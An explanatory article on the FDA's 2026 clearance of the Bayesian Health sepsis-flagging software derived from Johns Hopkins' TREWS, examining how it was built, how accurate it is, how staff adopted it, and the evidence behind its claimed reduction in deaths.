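# The FDA's 2026 clearance of the Johns Hopkins early-warning system for sepsis

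## What was cleared, and why sepsis is hard to catch early

On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, software that monitors the hospital records of adult patients and alerts staff when someone may have sepsis or may develop it within 24 hours. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's badly regulated response to an infection. Bayesian Health, a New York company, sells the software, which grew out of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) that researchers built at Johns Hopkins University. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reported that the tool had already reduced deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. That figure comes from a 2022 study of TREWS in five hospitals, not from the FDA's review. The clinical evidence that FDA (2026) summarized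 covers how accurately the software flags sepsis and includes no figures on deaths.

The cleared device works inside the electronic health record, the hospital's computer record of a patient's care. It uses 115 items from that record, including vital signs, laboratory results, medications, earlier illnesses and the complaint that brought the patient to the emergency department, and it recalculates the patient's risk of sepsis within an hour of new data arriving. If the risk crosses a threshold, the words "Sepsis Risk High" appear in the record. Staff should not diagnose sepsis from this flag alone. The software monitors adults throughout a stay in acute care, and the task is difficult because it includes patients whom no one suspects of having sepsis.

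### What counts as sepsis

Sepsis starts with an infection, most often in the lungs, gut, skin or urinary tract. Bacteria cause most cases, but influenza or a fungus can also cause it, according to *About Sepsis*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Someone with pneumonia has sepsis only once the body's reaction to the pneumonia starts to damage organs, possibly ones far from the lungs. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) sets out the definition now in use, which requires life-threatening organ dysfunction.

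Doctors judge whether organs are failing with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a scorecard from the 1990s. It covers breathing, blood clotting, the liver, the heart and circulation, the brain and nerves, and the kidneys. Each of the six gets 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse function (*Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*), so the total runs from 0 to 24. Under Sepsis-3, the threshold for sepsis is a change of 2 points or more, according to Machado, Assunção and colleagues (2016) in *Getting a consensus*. Both points can come from one organ, or one point each from two. Because only the change counts, old kidney damage does not by itself mean that a patient with an infection has sepsis.

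The Sepsis-3 group based its choice of SOFA on the records of 1.3 million encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at 12 hospitals in southwestern Pennsylvania, including 148,907 patients with suspected infection. In intensive care, SOFA predicted death better than the older criteria and about as well as a more complicated score, and the group chose it because it was simpler, according to *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions*. A later update, SOFA-2, keeps the six organ systems and the 0-to-4 scale but changes some thresholds, as *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* describes. It has not yet replaced the original in the definition of sepsis.

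The most severe form of sepsis is septic shock, in which the circulation and cells are so impaired that death becomes much more likely. The Hospitalist's *Clinical question* reports hospital mortality above 10% for sepsis and above 40% for septic shock under the 2016 definitions.

These criteria are hard to apply at the bedside. No single test confirms sepsis, several of the SOFA points depend on blood tests that someone has to order, and the infection itself may only be suspected. Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017) also note in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* that physicians vary widely in how they identify sepsis, even in similar cases.

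CDC estimates that at least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and that at least 350,000 of them, roughly one in five, die in the hospital or leave it for hospice care. Sepsis Alliance (2022), an advocacy organization, splits the 350,000 into 270,000 hospital deaths and about 80,000 discharges to hospice. The study cited for the CDC estimates used records from 2009 to 2014. CDC also reports that one in three adults who die in a hospital had sepsis during the stay, though sepsis did not necessarily cause those deaths.

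Most sepsis cases begin before the patient gets to the hospital, and roughly a quarter to a third of patients had a healthcare visit in the week before, so there are chances to catch it. But the signs on the CDC's list are fever or shivering, a fast heartbeat, shortness of breath, confusion, clammy skin and severe pain, and each has more ordinary explanations. Flu causes fever and shivering, a blood clot in the lung causes breathlessness and a racing pulse, and an elderly patient can become confused for many reasons. The combination that points to sepsis often becomes clear only when organs are already failing.

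### What an hour of delay costs

Sepsis is treated mainly with antibiotics and with fluids or drugs that keep blood flowing to the organs, and sometimes with surgery. The argument for an early-warning system is that these treatments work better when given sooner. That argument relies heavily on two large American studies from 2017.

In 2013, New York State began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols. Within three hours, staff had to take blood cultures, measure lactate (a substance that can build up when tissues run short of oxygen) and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Seymour and colleagues analyzed 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals under this rule. Each extra hour staff took to finish all three steps was associated with 4% higher odds of death in the hospital. About 23% of these patients died, so 4% higher odds means a risk of death roughly 0.7 percentage points higher.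 The estimated risk was about 3 percentage points higher when staff finished at six hours than when they finished within the first hour. Each extra hour before antibiotics was also associated with 4% higher odds of death, but the time taken to finish the first large dose of fluid showed no clear link with death.

This result is limited as evidence for alerts because the New York analysis measured time from when staff began the sepsis protocol, after someone had already recognized the problem. The delay that an alert could shorten mostly comes before that. The team got a similar result when they measured from arrival in the emergency department, which strengthens the case for alerts, but the analysis still covered only patients whose doctors had spotted sepsis within six hours.

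*The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis*, by Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues, covered 35,000 patients at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California, all of whom got antibiotics within six hours of emergency registration. It found 9% higher odds of death for each hour between registration and antibiotics. The absolute increase in mortality grew with severity, from 0.3 percentage points an hour for sepsis without organ failure (a category in the older definitions the study used) to 0.4 for severe sepsis and 1.8 for septic shock.

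Before any adjustment, their data showed the opposite. Each hour of delay went with 11% *lower* odds of death, and patients who got antibiotics in the first hour died most often, at 11.4%. Doctors treat the sickest people first, so early treatment looks deadly until the analysis accounts for how sick they were. This is confounding, in which a difference between groups, other than the one being studied, could explain their different outcomes. When Liu and colleagues adjusted for severity of illness, each hour of delay went with higher odds of death. That result depends on how good the adjustment was. They used detailed data, including vital signs from the first hour and laboratory values from the first six, but could not rule out that teams who gave antibiotics quickly also did everything else quickly.

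Neither team assigned patients to early or late treatment at random, and Liu and colleagues doubt that deliberately delaying antibiotics in a trial would be considered ethical. A 2015 pooled analysis of 11 earlier studies, which both teams discuss, found no significant benefit from antibiotics within three hours. It estimated 16% higher odds of death with later treatment, close to the 14% in New York, but with much more uncertainty. The most likely explanation is that delay does harm, mostly to patients in shock. Liu and colleagues suggest that a modest delay may not raise mortality much when the diagnosis is still uncertain, as it will be for many of the patients a screening system flags before a doctor suspects anything.

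Press coverage has used a much larger figure. Health IT Outcomes ran the company's press release as *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, which said each hour of delayed treatment lowers survival "by as much as 7.6 percent." CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* rounded this to 8%. The figure comes from a 2006 study by Kumar and colleagues, which used data from 1989 to 2004 on 2,154 critically ill patients who were already in septic shock. It measured delay from when their blood pressure dropped and stayed low. As Liu and colleagues point out, the median patient waited six hours for an effective antibiotic and 56.2% of the group died, which suggests that care was slower than today's and that the patients selected were very sick. Some later studies could not confirm the result, according to *Systematic Review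 on the Effects of Prompt Antibiotic Treatment on Survival*. A drop of 7.6 points an hour is about four times the Kaiser estimate for shock and 25 times the Kaiser estimate for the mildest group, so it is a poor guide to how much an hour's delay affects survival for a typical patient on a hospital ward.

Hurrying can also do harm. Antibiotics can cause anything from a rash to severe *C. difficile* infection of the colon, and their use promotes resistance. A task force of the Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to support a 2016 guideline that called for antibiotics within one hour of recognizing sepsis. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* reports that task force members worried an hour might be too short for a proper investigation and that patients would get drugs they did not need.

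### Alarms that count abnormal signs

The simplest automatic alarms count abnormal measurements. The classic list is the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). *Sepsis in the burn patient* defines SIRS as at least two of these signs: a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C, a heart rate above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, and a white-cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimeter. From 1991 doctors defined sepsis as SIRS plus an infection, so a rule that counts these signs was an obvious choice to program into a hospital's record system.

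A patient with a broken hip and a lot of pain can easily have a pulse of 95 and take 22 breaths a minute, and so show two of the signs without having an infection. *Immune Mechanisms Underlying Susceptibility to Endotoxin Shock in Aged Hosts* reports that a second consensus conference raised this problem in 2001. Sepsis-3 dropped the SIRS requirement. Fixed cutoffs are also crude, because they treat a pulse of 91 the same as a pulse of 140 and don't account for what is normal for a particular patient.

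How well SIRS distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it depends on where it is used. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (Bignami, Berdini and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that measured this by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. SIRS scored 0.66 in one study and 0.84 in an emergency-department trial. Even a respectable score like 0.84 can come with many false alarms.

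Staff who see false alarms all day start to ignore them, a problem called alert fatigue. Bayesian Health says in its press release that clinicians ignore older monitoring tools because they send alerts constantly, often for patients whom staff have already identified or who turn out to be fine. The company is describing its competitors, so the claim calls for some caution. But it is easy to believe, because even an accurate tool can produce many false alarms when the condition it detects is rare.

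### Reading an accuracy figure

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that a system catches. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert. The FDA's summary calls these measures positive and negative percent agreement. Positive predictive value, the measure that nurses and doctors experience directly, is the share of alerts that are correct.

Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have sepsis, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

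| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| No alert | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The test catches 24 of the 30 cases. It also goes off for 97 of the 970 patients who do not have sepsis, so only 24 of its 121 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of about 20%. Four alerts in five are false, from a test that sounds quite accurate. In general,

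$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

where PPV is the positive predictive value and prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. When prevalence is low, the second term in the denominator dominates. Raising sensitivity to a perfect 100% in the example would lift the positive predictive value only to 24%. Raising specificity from 90% to 95% would lift it to 33%.

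Prevalence matters more than either. If 300 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same test would give 240 true alarms and 70 false ones, so 77% of its alarms would be right. A test's alarms are therefore more often right when it is used on patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis than when it is used to screen everybody. Neri Cohen, who heads Bayesian Health's clinical enterprise, puts prevalence at 2 to 4% across acute care and 20 to 40% among suspected patients.

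The invented test is close to the real one. The FDA reports a sensitivity of 79.4% and a specificity of 89.5% for the cleared device, at a prevalence of about 3%. One patient can set off several alerts, and 11.7% of all individual alerts were correct. None of these measures shows whether clinicians learned anything new from an alert, because a correct alert can count as a success even if it appears an hour after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

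## Building the system and putting it into five hospitals, 2015 to 2020

TREWS began as a model for a narrower problem, predicting septic shock in intensive care. Katharine Henry, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, and her co-authors Hager, Pronovost and Saria (2015) presented the model in *A targeted real-time early warning score (TREWScore) for septic shock*. They developed it because software at the time could detect severe sepsis or shock in progress but could not identify patients who were heading for shock.

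### The 2015 score

The team used records from MIMIC-II, a public research database of patients treated in the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2007. Of 16,234 patients, 2,291 (about 14%) went into septic shock under the older definitions, which required sepsis with organ dysfunction and blood pressure that stayed low despite fluids. The team built the model on 13,181 patients and tested it on the other 3,053.

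TREWScore is a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for estimating how soon an event will happen:

$$\lambda(t \mid X) = \lambda_0(t)\,\exp(X\beta^{T})$$

Here λ is the patient's risk of shock at time *t*, λ₀ is a baseline risk common to all patients, *X* is the patient's current set of measurements, and β is a list of weights, one per measurement. Because the weighted sum is an exponent, a one-unit rise in a measurement multiplies the risk by a fixed factor. With a weight of 0.7, the risk roughly doubles. The team started with 54 candidate measurements and used a method called the lasso, which shrinks the weights of unhelpful measurements to zero. That left 27, including breathing rate, blood pressure, the SIRS criteria and the SOFA score.

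Treatment makes such a model hard to train. When a patient with severe sepsis gets a large dose of fluid and never goes into shock, the fluid may have prevented it, or the patient might not have developed it anyway. If the training data count all such patients as safe cases, the model will underestimate how dangerous their readings were. The team therefore treated these patients' outcomes as unknown from the moment of treatment. For patients who went into shock despite treatment, they assumed that untreated shock could have started at any point between the treatment and the observed onset. They made 100 copies of the data with different plausible onset times, fitted a model to each copy and averaged the predictions.

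On the test patients, the score had an area under the curve of 0.83, against 0.73 for the Modified Early Warning Score, a general measure of deterioration. At the threshold the team chose, it identified 85% of the patients who later went into shock, a median of 28.2 hours before shock began. More than two-thirds of those it identified were identified before any sepsis-related organ dysfunction, by a median of 7.43 hours. A routine screening rule based on SIRS signs, suspected infection and either low blood pressure or high lactate identified 74%, with about as many false alarms.

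The score raised many false alarms. Its specificity was 67%, so it also flagged a third of the patients who never went into shock. Of the 3,011 test patients with a known outcome, 455 went into shock. The score would have flagged about 387 of these and about 843 of the others, or four in ten patients overall. Fewer than a third of these flags would have been correct.

The median lead time of 28.2 hours covers only patients whom the score caught. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, studied a later version of the Boston database and found that half of the patients who went into shock did so within 19.6 hours of entering intensive care, too soon for a 28-hour warning. Many of the patients whom the score caught must have crossed its threshold soon after they arrived. For them, the score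 worked more like a ranking of risk on admission than an alarm that goes off when something changes.

Niemantsverdriet and colleagues had wanted to use TREWScore at their own hospital in Utrecht. Of the 54 candidate measurements, they found 31 ready to use in their records, converted the units of seven, constructed 14 from other data and extracted one from free text. They could not reproduce the last, the time since the first organ dysfunction, because the 2015 paper did not define clearly when dysfunction starts. Their patients also differed, with sepsis in 14% of intensive-care stays, compared with 32% in Boston. They decided that even testing the score was not worth the effort.

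Hager and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. Their data came from one hospital, and some of the measurements relied on billing codes, which hospitals often assign after the fact. They also noted that nobody had studied whether treating patients many hours before shock helps, and that nobody knew how clinicians would respond to such a warning.

### The model that went live

The version that Johns Hopkins put into use had a different target, sepsis itself, and covered whole hospitals. Its developers trained it on five years of records from three hospitals, according to the interview study *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022). *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), the companion to the mortality study, is the fullest public account of how staff used the system. It was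 released as a preprint a year before *Nature Medicine* published it. The preprint lists the model's main techniques in a single sentence, with citations but no equations or weights, so an outsider can follow the ideas but could not rebuild the system from it.

The inputs were laboratory results, vital signs, clinical notes, and the patient's history of illnesses, procedures and medications. The developers left antibiotics out of the medication history. The preprint does not explain why, but an obvious reason is that an antibiotic order often means a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that relied on it would mostly flag cases that someone had already found. The remaining inputs can still contain such clues, since a doctor's worry may appear in the notes and a lactate result exists only because someone ordered the test.

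To adjust for different kinds of patient, the developers drew on the mixture of experts, a technique from the early 1990s. In place of one formula for everybody, the model has several smaller ones (the "experts") and a gate that decides how much each should count for a given patient. In its general form,

$$p(\text{sepsis} \mid x) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,p_k(x), \qquad \sum_k g_k(x) = 1$$

where $p_k$ is the estimate from expert *k* and $g_k$ is the weight the gate gives it. Take an invented patient on dialysis with a very high creatinine level, which in most people would be a sign of failing kidneys. An expert fitted mostly to people with healthy kidneys might put the risk of sepsis at 60%, and one fitted mostly to people with chronic kidney disease might put it at 5%. If the gate weights them 10% and 90%, the combined estimate is 10.5%, and the patient probably sets off no alert. Real experts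 would not divide up so neatly. Training produces the groups, and they need not match any diagnosis. Henry and colleagues describe the result as a model that finds several types of sepsis by itself and that allows for chronic illnesses which can look like sepsis.

Missing data are a constant problem, because a hospital may check a patient's pulse every hour and white-cell count once a day. The preprint cites a method from a 2018 paper by Soleimani, Hensman and Saria that models each measurement as a curve over time, with a margin of uncertainty that widens when there are no recent readings. The method includes that uncertainty in the estimated risk. A simpler fix is to fill each gap with the last known value or an average, but this treats a guess as a measurement.

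The preprint cites work by Schulam and Saria on checking individual predictions as a way to suppress untrustworthy alerts. Their method estimates how much a prediction would change if the developers had trained the model on a different sample of patients. If it would change a lot, the model has probably seen few similar patients, and the system can hold back the alert. The preprint also cites methods for keeping a model from relying on patterns that vary between hospitals, such as local habits in ordering tests. The Utrecht team worried about this sort of problem.

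Every hospital ran the same model with the same weights, but the threshold differed. Before each launch, the developers ran the model on that hospital's past records and set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. The 82% sensitivity that later appeared in headlines was therefore close to a number the team had chosen in advance. It does show that the thresholds worked about as intended in live use. But any risk score can reach 80% sensitivity with a low enough threshold, so the number of false alerts at that sensitivity is a better test of the model.

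The version of TREWS that Henry and colleagues studied in their interviews sent an alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team had asked for something they could verify at the bedside, and the developers worried that staff would reject a warning if they could not yet see anything wrong. The 2015 score had flagged most patients before their organs began to fail. TREWS at this hospital gave up that extra warning time in exchange for alerts that doctors were more likely to believe.

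### What happens when an alert appears

The alert appears as an icon next to the patient's name in the list on the clinician's screen. It doesn't trigger a pop-up or a pager, and staff can keep working without responding to it. A nurse may look first, and can pass the alert on if the patient seems confused or has signs of a new or worsening infection. A physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, then clicks the icon to open the TREWS page inside the patient's record.

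The page lists the measurements behind the alert, with stars beside the most important. The software chooses which to star by replacing each value in turn with the average for all patients and checking how much the risk estimate changes. The page also shows the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, and the sepsis treatments the patient has already had. The clinician can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information comes in. Confirming sepsis leads to a section for ordering and tracking treatment.

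At the hospital where the interviews took place, TREWS replaced a cruder alert that popped up for any patient with two SIRS signs and one sign of organ dysfunction. One physician there called the old alert "irritating" because it prompted for a new lactate test whenever anyone opened the chart, even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis. The hospital had no usable log of the old alerts, so the researchers could not compare the two systems directly.

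The rollout started in that hospital's emergency department in November 2017 and reached its inpatient units in March 2018. Henry and colleagues do not name this 285-bed community hospital, but the dates fit Howard County General Hospital in Maryland, the first site in the adoption study. Suburban Hospital followed in October 2018, then Bayview Medical Center in February 2019, Johns Hopkins Hospital in April, and Sibley Memorial Hospital in May. At each site, staff and developers explained the tool to clinicians while the alerts ran unseen in the background, then tried it with a small group of users before turning it on everywhere.

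### Two years of alerts

The adoption study covers all five hospitals up to the end of March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 encounters in that time. Henry and colleagues identified sepsis cases afterwards using automated criteria. These required signs of suspected infection and organ dysfunction within 48 hours of each other, and were meant to exclude dysfunction with another cause. By those criteria, 9,805 encounters (2.1%) involved sepsis. The table below shows the published counts and figures derived from them by subtraction.

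| Encounters | Met sepsis criteria | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert, confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Alert, evaluated but not confirmed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| Alert, never evaluated | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |
| No alert | 1,772 | 436,056 | 437,828 |
| Total | 9,805 | 459,614 | 469,419 |

TREWS flagged 8,033 of the 9,805 sepsis encounters (82%). It flagged 31,591 encounters in total, so about one in four of those with an alert met the criteria for sepsis. About 95% of the encounters without sepsis had no alert, but because only 2% of all encounters involved sepsis, the other 5% came to more than 23,000 encounters.

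The share of alerts that clinicians confirmed was somewhat higher than the share that met the criteria. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the encounters with alerts and confirmed the alert in 38% of those. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* (2022) combined two of these figures in reporting that "in 82% of sepsis cases, the AI was accurate nearly 40% of the time." That sentence has no clear meaning. The 82% is the share of sepsis encounters that got an alert, and the 38% is the share of evaluated alerts, on patients with and without sepsis, that clinicians confirmed.

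A more troubling result, in the first row of the table, is that about half of the encounters in which a clinician confirmed sepsis (5,256 of 10,644) did not meet the study's criteria for it. There are innocent explanations. Automated criteria miss real cases, doctors may reasonably suspect sepsis and rule it out hours later, and quick treatment may have kept some patients' infections from getting worse. But the alerts may also have led some doctors to treat sepsis that was not there, giving patients unnecessary antibiotics. Henry and colleagues raise the risk of over-prescription, but they had no good way to measure it and left it for later work.

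The criteria may also slightly inflate the system's measured sensitivity. They include orders that suggest a suspected infection, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place such orders. A borderline patient could therefore be classified as a sepsis case only because of an alert. The published counts don't show how large this effect is.

Albert Wu, a co-author of the study, called TREWS a breakthrough because earlier systems "guessed wrong much more often than they get it right," according to Smith's article for the American Medical Association, *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*. By the study's criteria, TREWS was also wrong about three times in four. It is fair to say that it was wrong less often than older tools, but the difference is hard to quantify. Johns Hopkins gave the accuracy of earlier tools as 2% to 5%. The preprint compares TREWS with a widely used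 system whose alerts were right 2.4% of the time, but that figure is per alert, and one patient can have many alerts. The TREWS figures are per encounter, which makes any system look better.

The response rate is more impressive. Clinicians responded to 53% of TREWS alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours, although they were not required to. Earlier studies of alerts in hospital records typically found response rates between 6% and 45%. At least one TREWS evaluation was entered by each of 1,965 clinicians.

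### The 1.85 hours

Henry and colleagues also asked whether patients got antibiotics sooner when clinicians used the tool. They could study this in only 3,775 of the 8,033 sepsis encounters with an alert. They left out patients whose doctors had ordered antibiotics before the alert, since the alert could not have sped up that decision. They also left out those who got no antibiotics in the 24 hours after the alert, and those whose alert came before they had a bed in the emergency department. The 82% sensitivity includes these patients, so it overstates how often TREWS could have affected the first antibiotic order.

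Among the 3,775 patients, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (95% confidence interval, 1.66 to 2.00) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. The difference was 1.12 hours when a clinician evaluated the patient within three hours, whether they confirmed or dismissed the alert.

The 1.85-hour difference is between patients whose clinician quickly agreed with the TREWS alert and patients whose clinician did not. All of them had an alert and were in hospitals that had TREWS, so the difference is not the time that TREWS saves. Scientific American more or less treated it that way, reporting that the algorithm helped staff treat sepsis "nearly two hours earlier on average." Clinicians confirm and treat clear cases quickly. A doctor who has just recorded that a patient has sepsis will usually order antibiotics, and would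 often have done so without any software.

The researchers adjusted for age, severity, symptoms, time of day, workload and the clinician's experience with the tool, which changed the estimate only from 1.90 to 1.85 hours. They could not adjust for how ill the patient looked to the person at the bedside. Some of the difference may well come from the alerts, but measuring how much would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors saw no alert.

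### Who dismissed correct alerts

Clinicians also dismissed alerts on patients who did have sepsis. To study these mistakes, Henry and colleagues used a more strictly defined group of 2,463 patients. Clinicians had responded to each patient's alert within three hours, and each patient went on to receive antibiotics for at least four days (or until they died, entered hospice or moved to another hospital). Clinicians had dismissed the alert for 712 of these patients, or 29%.

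Where clinicians worked made the biggest difference to whether they dismissed a correct alert. After adjustment, emergency staff were about half as likely as inpatient staff to dismiss one. Clinicians who had evaluated another alert in the past month were a third less likely to dismiss one. Most first alerts came in the emergency department, so staff there had more practice with the tool. They also see patients before the diagnosis is settled.

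Clinicians were about 20% more likely to dismiss correct alerts between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., perhaps because emergency departments fill up through the evening and dismissing an alert is quicker than working through the page. There was also a small sign of alert fatigue. When a unit had received unusually many alerts in the previous day, clinicians were 6% less likely to evaluate a new one in time.

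Clinicians were less likely to dismiss alerts on patients over 70. They were 46% more likely to dismiss them when the patient was severely ill in general, which can hide sepsis, and 28% more likely when the patient had at most one of three familiar signs: raised lactate, an abnormal white-cell count and an abnormal temperature. This last result is a problem for an early-warning system, because doctors are most likely to miss patients without the usual signs, so an alert could be most useful for them.

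### What 20 clinicians said

Between October 2018 and April 2019, the interviewers spoke to 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. All of them preferred it to the old pop-up. Several called it a "second pair of eyes," and emergency staff used it to decide whom to see next. They still saw the diagnosis as theirs to make. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see," meaning what a doctor picks up by looking at and talking to the patient.

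Few of them understood how it worked. Some thought it checked measurements against fixed cutoffs, as the old alarm had. This did not bother them much. They trusted the tool because they had watched it over many patients, because a colleague or department head vouched for it, or because they had met the developers and could ask for changes.

The clinicians in the interviews said that knowing why the system had raised a particular alert would not change their decision, and they rarely had time to explore the details. This weakens the case for one popular explanation of the high response rate. Kathleen Blake, an adviser at the American Medical Association, told Smith that the researchers had opened the "black box" by showing users what triggered each alert, and the preprint suggests something similar. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026,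 gives more credit to involving nurses and intensive-care doctors early in the design. The interviews fit that explanation better, but the commentary compares TREWS with only one other system and acknowledges that the two differed in several other ways.

Some clinicians also worried that colleagues would defer to a tool and stop assessing patients for themselves, and one said they had already seen this happen. Others thought regulators might use such systems to impose standard treatment even when the doctor at the bedside disagreed. When asked what would persuade them to act on an alert before any symptoms appeared, some said they would want evidence from a clinical trial. Others said they would first have to dismiss an alert and later learn that the patient had sepsis.

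The twenty people interviewed all worked at one hospital and had agreed to talk, so their views can't be generalized to the nearly 2,000 people who used the system. That hospital was also the first to get TREWS and had unusually close contact with its developers, so its staff probably welcomed the tool more than staff elsewhere did.

### "5.7 hours" and "2 to 48 hours" earlier

Publicity for the system has given several figures for how early it detects sepsis, often without saying earlier than what. In July 2022 the university's announcement, which appeared in Medical Xpress as *AI speeds sepsis detection to prevent hundreds of deaths* (2022), said "hours earlier than traditional methods." The company gave a more exact figure, a "significant lead time (5.7 hours earlier)," in Medical Laboratory Observer's *Bayesian Health and Johns Hopkins University announce results*, but did not say what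 event it was measured from. Johns Hopkins Medicine reported an average of nearly six hours earlier than traditional methods, but only for the most severe cases. This is probably the company's figure, rounded, with a restriction that the company left out.

"Traditional methods" could mean an older alarm, a doctor's first suspicion or the first order for antibiotics, and these can be hours apart. An older alarm is the least likely, at least at the interview hospital, where the researchers had no records of past alerts to compare with. The preprint of the adoption study does not contain the 5.7-hour figure. Without a stated comparison, the figure does not show how much sooner patients were treated.

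The wider range appeared in news coverage of the FDA clearance in 2026. 24x7's *FDA approves AI early warning system* says the system detects sepsis "two to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods." Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Clears AI-Based Sepsis Detection System for Approval*, which relays CIDRAP's report, is clearer about the comparison and says the system detects sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it.

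A lead time measured from a doctor's suspicion depends on the doctor as much as on the software. If nobody thinks of sepsis for two days, even a mediocre alarm can be 48 hours early. "Up to" also describes only the extreme case, and neither article reports a median or the number of patients who had a warning that long. The 1.85-hour figure has problems, but it is the only one of these later figures with a clear definition. It measures the difference in antibiotic timing between patients with and without a quickly confirmed alert, rather than lead time.

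### The company and its owners

Suchi Saria, the senior author of the 2015 paper, runs the machine learning and healthcare lab at Johns Hopkins and founded Bayesian Health as a university spin-off. Her young nephew died of sepsis. She said no one suspected it until he was in the late stages of septic shock, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. Freethink says work on TREWS began in 2015, but Smith mentions eight years of research before the 2022 papers. That suggests a start in about 2014, which fits better with a first paper in August 2015.

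Bayesian Health led and managed the rollout at all five hospitals, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine. Saria and the university both hold equity in the company. Under a license agreement between the company and the university, Saria, Henry and Johns Hopkins are each entitled to a share of the revenue. The adoption study discloses all this and adds that the university reviewed and approved the arrangement under its conflict-of-interest rules. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation funded the research. Saria also reported grants from other bodies, including the FDA.

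The raw counts come from hospital records and the log of the TREWS page, and these interests are no reason to doubt them. The interests matter more for choices such as how to define a sepsis case, which patients to leave out and which comparison to emphasize. Some of those choices had outside support, such as the three-hour limit for a timely response, which matches Medicare's quality measure for sepsis. But people with a financial stake in TREWS helped make them, and the university that announced the findings to the press also stood to gain.

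## The 2022 study behind the claim of nearly 20% fewer deaths

The claim that TREWS cut sepsis deaths by nearly 20% rests on one study, which *Nature Medicine* published in July 2022 together with the adoption study. Its analysis covers 6,877 patients with sepsis in the same five hospitals, all of whom set off an alert. A clinician confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them, and these patients died less often than the other 2,657.

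TREWS flagged every patient in both groups, so the study has no group that went without the system. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* makes the causal claim in its title. In Undark's *Sepsis sneaks up on thousands Americans every year*, Cyrus Shariat, an intensive-care physician in California, takes the view that the study shows only that the alert system "is more effective if someone responds to it."

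### From 590,736 encounters to 6,877

The analysis leaves out half of the sepsis cases that the researchers identified.

| | Encounters |
| --- | --- |
| Monitored by TREWS | 590,736 |
| Met the study's criteria for sepsis | 13,680 |
| Left out: no alert | 2,458 |
| Left out: antibiotics before the alert | 3,006 |
| Left out for other reasons | 1,339 |
| Analyzed | 6,877 |

TREWS missed 2,458 cases, 18% of the total, which matches the 82% sensitivity in the adoption study. In another 3,006 cases, more than a quarter of the sepsis cases TREWS flagged, the patient was already on antibiotics when the alert came. The remaining 1,339 cases, a figure obtained by subtraction, include patients who got no antibiotics in the 24 hours after the alert. Scientific American gave larger totals, more than 760,000 encounters and 17,000 cases of sepsis, probably because it counted encounters that the researchers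 excluded before the first row of this table.

Leaving out the first two groups makes sense because an alert could not have sped up their first dose, but any benefit the study found therefore applies to only half of the sepsis patients in these hospitals. The study also excludes patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it does not measure any harm to them from unnecessary antibiotics.

### The difference in deaths

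In the promptly confirmed group, 14.6% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 19.2% in the other group, a difference of 4.6 percentage points, or 24% in relative terms. After adjustment, the difference was 3.34 points (95% confidence interval, 1.7 to 5.1).

The study reports the adjusted relative reduction in deaths as 18.2% in the results table and 18.7% (interval 9.4% to 27.0%) in the abstract. The half-point difference doesn't affect the argument, but the abstract's figure spread, and later papers such as *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* still quote it. The claim of "nearly 20%" comes from rounding that figure up further.

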